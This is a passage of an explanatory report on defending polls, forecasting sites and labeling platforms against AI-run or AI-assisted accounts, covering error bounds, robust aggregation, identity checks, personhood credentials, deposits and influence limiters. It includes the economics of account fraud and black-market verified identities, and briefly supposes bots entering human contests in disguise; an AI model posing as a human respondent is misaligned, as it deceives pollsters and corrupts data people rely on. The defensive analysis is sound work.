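A pollster who doesn't know how the AI entries answered can still work out how wrong the result could be, using only the observed result and an upper limit on the share of bad entries. Horowitz and Manski (1992) derived the limits on the error in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, and *Econometrica* published a later version in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*.

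In the earlier poll on the environment, 440 of 1,000 responses (44%) expressed a great deal of worry. Suppose the pollster knows only that at most 100 responses came from AI-run accounts. If there were 100 and all of them expressed that worry, then 340 of the 900 people did too, or 38%. If none of the 100 did, then 440 of the 900 people did, or 49%. The true figure for the people who answered must lie between 38% and 49%.

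The range is wider if the 100 are people who let a chatbot answer for them, because their own opinions belong in the total and the pollster doesn't know them. The true figure could then be anywhere from 34%, if all 100 recorded a worry they don't feel, to 54%, if all 100 feel a worry they didn't record. Horowitz and Manski proved that neither range can be narrowed without more information.

Here are the ranges for a poll that reports 50%, at some of the AI shares that Zhang and colleagues' tests imply.

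| Highest plausible AI share | True figure if AI-run accounts gave the bad answers | True figure if AI answered in place of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% to 50.5% | 49% to 51% |
| 4% (Prolific) | 48% to 52% | 46% to 54% |
| 10% (Cint Theorem) | 44% to 56% | 40% to 60% |
| 18% (Qualtrics panel) | 39% to 61% | 32% to 68% |
| 40% (Mechanical Turk) | 17% to 83% | 10% to 90% |

These ranges do not include ordinary sampling error. They are for the worst case, in which every AI entry gave the same answer, which is realistic for an attack but very pessimistic for unrelated people using chatbots.

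A threshold that cuts the AI share from 10% to 0.9% narrows the first range to about half a point either side, while one that raises the share to 14% widens the range to 42–58%. A 50-to-48 lead is safe from AI-run accounts only if they supply less than 2% of the answers. The limit drops to 1% if AI answered for real people, because each bad answer could both add a false supporter on one side and hide a true one on the other.

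The weak point is that someone has to supply the upper limit. Horowitz and Manski cite a 1986 reference work, written well before chatbots were a concern, that puts gross errors in routine data at 1% to 10%. The platform shares in the table are estimates from small samples, not upper limits, so a cautious pollster would use a higher figure.

### What a median can resist

Forecasting sites publish medians, which limit the influence of both a single extreme forecast and a group of accounts. Suppose 100 people give forecasts spread evenly between 20% and 60%, with a median of 40%. If an operator adds 20 accounts that all forecast 99%, the median moves to the 60th forecast from the bottom, which is 44%. The average would have risen from 40% to about 50%.

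Extreme forecasts don't help the operator, because 20 accounts at 61% would have moved the median just as far. Close agreement among people limits the damage. If their forecasts had ranged only from 38% to 42%, the same 20 accounts would have moved the median to 40.4%. Fifty accounts would move it to the 75th percentile of people's forecasts. Metaculus's recency weights, described earlier, greatly weaken this protection.

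Horowitz and Manski also give limits for medians. If AI-run accounts made at most 10% of the forecasts on a question, the median of the human forecasts must lie between the 45th and 55th percentiles of all the forecasts. A site could publish that range next to its headline figure without deciding which accounts are AI-run.

Another option is a truncated mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest entries and averages the rest. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) shows that a truncated mean is the best possible rule under one common measure of error when some experts are honest and others are trying to mislead. In the example above, dropping 20 entries from each end also gives 44%. The proof covers only experts who recommend a decision. The paper leaves forecasts, which give a hostile expert more ways to cheat, for later work. It also reports that even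 the best rule remains vulnerable in more general settings.

### Errors that everyone shares

When forecasters' mistakes are correlated, fewer of them cancel out, and n forecasters are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With r = 0.5, 100 forecasters count as 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two independent forecasters. Adding more would never bring that number above two, because the limit is 1/r.

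In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested how much combining AI answers reduces error, using 2.5 million answers from 15 downloadable models to 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. When 30 copies of one model answered, their errors correlated at about 0.9, making them equivalent to 1.1 independent copies. Combining them reduced the error by 1.7% for the typical model. If the copies had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Switching from an average to a median doesn't help, because every copy is off by a similar amount in the same direction.

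Letting the copies debate their answers for three rounds didn't help either. It cut their disagreement by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. A platform should therefore not treat close agreement among many accounts as a sign of accuracy. Using different models worked better, but 30 answers from different models still counted as only about 1.7. These were fairly small models answering without a web search, so the exact figures may not carry over to the best current forecasting bots.

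Evidence from real forecasting questions is similar, though the models are older. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro puts it at 1.3). Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make 100 people worth about three to nine independent ones.

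That comparison is a little unfair to the models. Two forecasters who both put a 10% chance on something that then happens have the same error, even if 10% was the right estimate. Some of the correlation therefore comes from outcomes nobody could have foreseen, and changing the mix of forecasters can't remove that part.

Spiro also looked for signs that AI had pulled the human crowd towards AI's mistakes. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Community Prediction moved towards the models' answers, but no further than its general movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few people can have been relying on AI to forecast, so it is weak evidence about a site in 2026.

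The formula also shows how a large group of AI-run accounts would affect an average. Suppose 100 people's errors correlate at 0.2, so that they count as 4.8 independent forecasters. An operator adds 50 accounts, all running on one model. Each is as accurate as a person, and their errors correlate at 0.9 with one another and 0.2 with the people's. The 150 together count as only 3.6 independent forecasters, though adding just one of these accounts would have done almost no harm. A reputation threshold would have admitted all 50, since none of them forecasts badly.

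Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* shows that combining AI forecasts improved scores, but that adding more bots soon stopped helping. Against the Pro Forecasters, the top-ranked bot scored −4.51 alone, while teams of the best two to ten bots all scored around −2. A team of four did best, though by a margin too small to mean much. Scores declined beyond ten bots and leveled off at about 50.

Shared errors probably explain why ten bots did no better than two. Performance declined after that because the extra bots were worse forecasters. Metaculus's review of the field, *AI forecasting in 2026*, therefore recommends combining three to seven forecasts from different model families. A site that wanted to count AI forecasts would do well to admit a few good, dissimilar bots.

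Shared errors can make a majority label less accurate even when the individual workers become more accurate. Five workers who are each right 80% of the time, and who make unrelated mistakes, produce a correct majority label 94% of the time. If three of them are replaced by workers who copy a model that is right 90% of the time, each copier is more accurate than the person they replaced and more likely to pass a test made of gold questions. But the three copiers always agree, so the majority label always matches the model's answer and its accuracy falls to 90%. With only two copiers, accuracy stays at 94% because the three other workers can still outvote them.

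### What a strict cut costs

Excluding most of the crowd also loses what those people knew. A Metaculus employee tested this on up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions, each with at least 50 forecasters. The employee ranked members by their reputation when each question opened, then recalculated the Community Prediction using only the top 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 30.

Small groups of the best members almost always did worse than the whole crowd. The best five did worse even than the remaining members. The best 30 beat the remaining members on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters but did worse on questions with more. Removing only the 5 to 30 members with the lowest reputations also made the forecast slightly less accurate.

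One explanation is that a large crowd keeps updating, while a few experts' forecasts go stale. Another is that the reputation score started every new member below average, so removing the lowest scorers mostly removed newcomers. That would be a flaw in a measure of skill, but most reputation thresholds work this way, and here the newcomers were worth keeping. The differences were small, and the questions date from before Metaculus stopped weighting forecasts by past performance in 2024. Capable bots were rare when those questions were asked, and a newcomer today is more likely to be software.

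The Pro Forecasters' success doesn't contradict this result, because Pros earn money and can discuss each question. A filter that only ranks accounts provides neither pay nor discussion.

In a poll, losing people makes the result less precise. If a threshold excludes 40% of 1,500 people, the margin of error on a percentage grows from 2.5 to 3.3 points. The pollster can make up for that by inviting more people, though it costs more. Losing particular kinds of people is harder to make up for. Suppose 60% of the public belongs to a group in which 30% support a policy, and the other 40% to a group in which 55% do, so that overall support is 40%. If the threshold admits 70% of the first group and 45% of the second, it still admits 60% of people overall, but the poll will show 37.5% support. A pollster who knows about the two groups can correct for this by giving the second more weight. Otherwise,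 the published figure will be wrong even if no AI is involved.

Westwood warns that harder tests for AI could exclude people with less schooling and people answering in a second language. Tchernichovski and Jacoby worry that strict identity checks could exclude undocumented workers and political minorities, who have good reason to refuse them. They also describe a warning sign that excludes no one. AI answers vary less than people's, so if a survey's answers grow more alike from one year to the next, the AI share may be rising even though each response looks normal.

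The platforms differ in how errors are discovered and what can be done about them in the meantime. Labeling has two rows in the table because buyers can check facts but not preferences.

| | Is there a true answer to check against? | How does an error show? | Which aggregate holds up best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | Usually not. Election polls are an exception, once officials have counted the votes. | Often it doesn't. A face-to-face survey may disagree, or answers may become unusually alike. | A percentage published with worst-case bounds, or an average of polls that use different panels |
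| Forecasting sites | Yes, once the event has happened or failed to happen | In the scores, weeks or years later, and only clearly over many questions | A median or truncated mean of forecasters who don't all rely on the same model |
| Labeling, where items have a right answer | Yes, if the buyer pays to have some items checked | In wrong answers to checked items, including mistakes that several workers share | A majority vote in which copies of one model can't form the majority |
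| Labeling, where items ask for a preference | No | In labels that follow one model's choices more closely than people normally do | The share of people choosing each option, with worst-case bounds, after discounting agreement that comes from copying a model |

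## What can platforms use besides reputation?

A good record can't show whether a person runs an account or how many other accounts the same operator has. Platforms that need to know can use other measures, from passport checks to prizes for openly automated accounts. The usefulness of each measure depends on how much it adds to the cost of every AI-run account, whether it stops real people from lending out their identities or pasting in AI answers, and which honest people it shuts out.

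### Identity documents and live face checks

Many services, like Prolific, check an identity document against a live selfie, but AI has made pictures of documents weak evidence. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) profiles the creator of OnlyFake, a website that let anyone generate realistic fake IDs. Scans of real IDs are also for sale, and *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) links them to an alleged breach at IDScan.net.

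AI can also fake the selfie, though that is harder, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that criminals now sell complete synthetic identities, from $200, that can pass companies' checks on new customers.

An operator has no reason to buy a $200 synthetic identity while real people will open accounts for about $13, the median offer in the small sample of job listings described earlier, and better detection of forgeries doesn't change that price. If $200 were the cheapest way to get an account, it would be a serious barrier. In the cost model, each account that survived a year would cost $370 if the platform removed 5% of accounts a month, and about $2,900 if it removed 20%. The 2,040 accounts needed to influence a poll on a panel of Prolific's size would then cost between $755,000 and $5.9 million,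 instead of the $49,000 to $386,000 they would cost with $13 accounts.

Many passports contain a chip with cryptographically signed data, including a face image. Platforms can defeat forgers by checking this data instead of relying on a photograph of the passport. Adler and colleagues note that ID cards in countries such as the United States often lack such a chip. A borrowed passport would still pass if its owner took the selfie.

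A platform's own mistakes can also weaken its identity checks. In July 2026, thieves who tried to open accounts at Polymarket's US exchange with other people's details, such as stolen Social Security numbers, gained access to those people's existing accounts. The bug affected nearly 500 users, according to Torpey (2026), in *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts*. On a platform that relied on reputation, a thief would also get the victim's good record.

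Document checks shut out many honest people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and others won't share one to take a survey. Reddit calls government ID the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" way to check for humans, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Reddit prefers to start with passkeys, which people use by unlocking their phone or computer. Passkeys don't reveal a person's identity, but Reddit concedes that they show only that "a human probably did something", and they don't limit how many accounts that person has.

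### Personhood credentials

Personhood credentials, the digital proofs of being a real and unique person mentioned earlier, are meant to reveal nothing else about their holders. Adler and colleagues describe a design that could work like this for a woman named Rosa:

1. Rosa shows an issuer, such as a state government, that she is a real person. She might use an existing document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or the word of people the issuer already trusts. The issuer checks that it hasn't served her before and records, for example, that her tax number has been used.
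2. Her phone creates a pair of linked numbers, a public key and a private key. She adds the public key to the issuer's list of valid keys and keeps the private key secret. The issuer doesn't have to record which key is hers.
3. When a survey panel asks whether she is a person, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the panel that she holds the private key for some public key on the list, without revealing which one.
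4. Her phone also combines her credential with the panel's name to compute a number called a nullifier, say 4471. (Real ones are much longer.) If she tries to open a second account there, the phone produces 4471 again and the panel refuses.
5. On a forecasting site, her phone computes a different number, say 9028. Nobody can tell that 4471 and 9028 belong to the same person, even if the panel, the forecasting site and the issuer pool their records.
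6. The credential expires after a while, or Rosa has to show again that she is its rightful holder. This limits how long a stolen or sold credential is useful.

This solves much of the problem Friedman and Resnick studied, in which a cheat returns under a new name. If the panel bans 4471, Rosa can't come back with the same credential. But a member the panel bans by mistake can't come back either.

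Adler and colleagues prefer several competing issuers, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. One person could then hold a credential from each issuer. If a panel accepted three issuers, an operator could get 2,040 accounts from 680 people. That would still be riskier than running 2,040 copies of a program, because any of the 680 could report the scheme, as an insider did at Op4G.

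A credential does not show whether its owner or an AI produced an answer. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them to AI, to appear wherever one credential can open unlimited accounts. A strict limit on accounts per credential makes each credential scarcer and more valuable to its owner, so it should cost more to borrow. But a person who opens one account and lets software use it, or who pastes in a chatbot's answers, passes every step above.

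Credentials exclude different people depending on how the issuer checks applicants. Document checks exclude people without documents. Vouching tends to exclude newcomers and isolated people. Biometric checks reach almost everyone, but DiResta notes that manual labor can wear down fingerprints, and that failures in India's Aadhaar identity system have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents.

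### World ID in 2026

The best-known private credential is World ID, issued by World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises, and World issues the credential if it hasn't seen those irises before. By January 2026, World had verified over 17 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity*. That is roughly one person in 500 worldwide, so a panel that required World ID would lose almost all its members.

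World has been making the credential easier to adopt. In April it announced it was open-sourcing the underlying protocol so that any app could use it (Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026)). In October it released its identity app in more than 150 countries, though the strongest of the app's three proofs still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*).

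People were selling these identities even before World's official launch in July 2023. Buyers in China paid as little as $30 for iris scans of people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. The project replied that its main concern was finished World IDs sold through black-market apps. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT again warned of a black market in April 2026. ZachXBT shared a screenshot of verified accounts on sale for as little as $0.50, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*.

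If that price is typical, an account verified as human costs less than a Gmail account, which one shop listed from about $1.37, according to DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*. The evidence is thin because a listing doesn't show that an account still works, and ZachXBT is a harsh critic of the project.

The best defense World offers against sold accounts is Face Auth, which compares a live selfie with the Orb's original photograph, stored on the user's phone. A new version for Zoom also compares both with the video feed, and the resulting badge lasts 24 hours by default, according to Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*. If a survey panel required a match before every survey, a buyer could no longer use an account without its original owner and would have to pay the owner each time. At 50 cents a selfie, the profit on a $1.50 survey would fall from $1.45 to 95 cents. The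 business would still be profitable, and owners could still take the selfie and let AI answer the survey.

World's AgentKit, introduced in March 2026, lets AI agents act on behalf of verified humans, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. This is useful if a platform wants to know who is responsible for an agent, but not if it wants a human opinion.

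A Kenyan court ordered World to delete biometric data because World had used payments in its cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. The Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion about consent, and Hong Kong's ordered World to stop scanning because the data collection was excessive. The payments may also explain the low prices, since someone who gets scanned only for the money has little reason to keep the credential.

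### Fees and deposits

A fee adds its full amount to the cost of each account, whether a person or software runs it. Elon Musk gave the cost to bot operators as one reason for charging for Twitter subscriptions. Adler and colleagues object that fees are hardest on people with low incomes and don't stop the most profitable abuse. Friedman and Resnick found much the same problem with entry fees. Asking for a credit card without charging it is even weaker, because people can get virtual cards.

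A refundable deposit separates honest members from operators better. Suppose a panel takes $20 and returns it after a year of good standing. An operator who loses 5% of accounts a month forfeits about $17 in deposits for each account that survives the year. At 20% a month, the loss is about $271 per surviving account. If the panel wrongly removes 1% of honest members a month, the average honest member loses about $2.30.

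Not everyone can spare $20 for a year, so a panel could instead hold back the first $20 a member earns, which takes 14 surveys at $1.50 each. The panel should give forfeited deposits to charity or spend them on audits, because keeping them would let it profit from its own mistaken bans.

A deposit does little to stop people from pasting in AI answers, since they lose it only if a researcher rejects their work, which rarely happens.

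### Limits on entries per account

A panel can also limit how many surveys each account takes, which reduces what an AI-run account can earn. If a platform removes a share h of accounts each month, an account lasts 1/h months on average, or 20 months if h is 5%. An operator who spends F dollars on an account and makes a profit of $1.45 per survey must complete F × h ÷ 1.45 surveys a month to break even.

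| Cost of opening an account | Break-even at 5% monthly removal | Break-even at 20% monthly removal |
|---|---|---|
| $13, a hired person | 0.4 surveys a month | 1.8 |
| $33, a hired person plus a $20 fee | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| $200, a synthetic identity | 6.9 | 27.6 |

With a $20 fee and 20% removal, a limit of four surveys a month would make these accounts unprofitable. At 5% removal, the limit would have to be one survey a month. Even the four-survey limit would hold honest members to $6 a month, so people who depend on survey income would probably leave.

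The limit also reduces how much any one AI-assisted participant can contribute. It doesn't stop an operator with many accounts from shifting a particular poll, because that takes only one answer from each account. A forecasting site that publishes a median already counts each account only once.

All of this assumes an operator can't open more accounts, so the limit has to apply to each person. A platform can enforce a per-person limit only with an identity check or a credential.

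### Inviting people instead of accepting volunteers

Westwood urges scientists to reconsider relying on online samples that anyone can easily join. The main alternative is a probability sample, in which the pollster selects people at random from a list, such as postal addresses or registered voters, and invites only the people selected.

Mailing single-use invitation codes to randomly chosen addresses makes an attack harder than any other measure in this section does. Suppose a pollster mails codes to 10,000 of a country's 130 million addresses. Each address has one chance in 13,000 of being drawn, so an attacker would need to control 390,000 addresses to expect 30 invitations.

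People invited to fill in an online questionnaire can still ask a chatbot to do it. In-person interviews make this far harder but cost much more. Address lists miss people without a fixed address, and voter files omit anyone who hasn't registered.

The bigger weakness is that many people ignore invitations. If one in ten replies and half of those support a policy, 5% of everyone invited are known supporters and 5% are known opponents. The other 90% could all support it or all oppose it, so under worst-case reasoning like Horowitz and Manski's, true support could lie anywhere from 5% to 95%. Pollsters assume that people who don't reply would answer much like similar people who do, and adjust the results accordingly. Volunteer panels need a stronger version of that assumption, because most of the public never joined them.

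Many researchers can't afford this method. A student who can pay 200 volunteers $1.50 each can't pay for 10,000 letters. Random invitations also don't suit forecasting sites, which want people who forecast well, or labeling jobs that need a particular skill.

### Making accounts earn their influence

Forecasting sites can use a rule that limits the harm from AI-run accounts without identifying them. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami designed such a rule, the "influence limiter," in 2007 for systems that recommend books or films from users' ratings, and summarized it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

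A reputation threshold gives an account full influence once it qualifies. The influence limiter lets each account start with almost none and gain more only as its past entries prove useful. Here is how it might work on a forecasting site that uses Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

1. The site chooses n, the number of false accounts it wants to withstand, and c, the total damage it will tolerate from them. Each new account starts with a balance of c/n.
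2. When an account forecasts, the site moves the aggregate only part of the way towards that forecast. The fraction equals the account's balance, up to a maximum of 1.
3. When the outcome is known, the site compares the aggregate's Brier score just before and just after the account's forecast. It adds any improvement to the balance and subtracts any harm.

Suppose n is 1,000 and c is 1, so a newcomer starts with a balance of 0.001. The aggregate is 50% and the newcomer forecasts 90%. The site moves the aggregate a thousandth of the way, to 50.04%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.2496, and the newcomer's balance rises to 0.0014. The table shows how the balance grows if the same thing happens on every question.

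| Successful forecasts so far | Influence on the next question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 2.9% |
| 15 | 15% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 22 | 100% |

A miss of the same size cuts a small balance by about 40%, so a forecaster who is right nine times in ten would need closer to 30 questions than 22.

#### Why the damage is bounded

A Brier score can't get worse by more than 1. If the site moves the aggregate only a tenth of the way towards a forecast, the score can't get worse by more than 0.1. An account therefore can't lose more than its balance on any question, and over its lifetime it can't do more net harm than the c/n it started with. A thousand accounts with 0.001 each can together add at most 1 to the sum of the site's Brier scores, which is the same as making 100 forecasts worse by 0.01 each.

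Under this method, an account that forecasts well for a year and then turns hostile can undo only what it contributed, plus its tiny starting balance. Copying the published aggregate earns nothing, because a copy doesn't move it. An operator's accounts can't build one another up either. If one pushes the aggregate the wrong way so that another can correct it, the second gains no more than the first loses.

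The guarantee covers total error without weighting questions by importance, so an operator could build up a balance on questions about aircraft deliveries and use it on one that officials are watching. A site could reduce this risk by keeping separate balances by subject, but honest members would then have to start again in each subject.

Forecasting questions also stay open for months. An account that used its full balance on 100 open questions at once could do 100 times the permitted damage, so the site would have to divide the balance among them. Resnick and Sami also count only the immediate change in the prediction. If a false forecast misleads other members into changing theirs, the rule doesn't lower the account's balance for that.

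#### What honest newcomers lose

The limiter discards most of the information new members provide because it can't yet distinguish them from attackers. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information discarded from each honest member's entries is at most proportional to log(n/c). Because this bound is logarithmic, it only doubles when the limiter must withstand a million false accounts instead of a thousand, with c still at 1. In the example, a newcomer would then need about 43 successful forecasts instead of 22.

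That is a small burden for regulars but a large one for everyone else. Few entrants in a Metaculus Cup answer most of its fifty or so questions, so most entrants would never gain much influence, even though newcomers' forecasts can be worth counting. A site could give new accounts more influence, but it would then have to tolerate more damage or protect itself against fewer accounts.

Resnick and Sami also proved that any rule that withstands n false accounts must, in the worst case, discard about as much information as their limiter does. An attacker can create accounts that guess at random, and some of them will look skilled for a while. It takes many entries to tell these accounts from people who know something. If the number of false accounts were unlimited, the rule would have to ignore honest members completely. The limiter therefore works best alongside a document check or a credential,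 which gives the site a realistic value for n.

#### Why it fails for polls

The limiter works only if someone can check whether each entry helped. Forecasting sites and buyers of factual labels can do this, but pollsters can't. The limiter will give a good AI as much influence as a good person, which a forecasting site may welcome.

A pollster could reward agreement with other respondents instead, but that would reduce the weight of people with unusual opinions and favor software that gives typical answers. It would also treat some opinions as better than others, when a poll is meant to count them equally. Preference labels have the same problem, and in the Community Notes simulations, enough bad raters could change the verdict they were scored against.

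### A separate track for declared bots

The measures so far try to make it harder for bots to pose as human. A platform can also reduce the incentive to pose, without shutting anyone out, by giving bots an official place to compete. Suppose a bot could expect to win $500 in a contest for humans if it went undetected, but the organizers catch half of the disguised bots and pay them nothing. Entering in disguise is then worth $250 on average, so even an unscrupulous developer would do better to enter a bot contest with expected winnings of $300.

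Metaculus's bot tournaments and X's labeled AI note writers already work this way. They also let the platforms study the bots' work.

Personhood credentials could make such a track easier to police. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could show that a real person stands behind it without naming that person. A site could then allow each person one bot, as Metaculus does for prizes, and a suspension would apply to the owner. Adler and colleagues also expect unverified agents to look more suspicious as more honest operators verify theirs. Some of the people under suspicion would simply value their privacy.

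A separate track for declared AI accounts would help surveys much less, because buyers wouldn't pay as much for declared AI answers when they can run a language model themselves for a few cents. Someone who fills in surveys for money would therefore lose nearly all the income by declaring the account. Someone trying to shift a poll would have no reason to declare it, since the pollster would leave out any answer labeled as AI.
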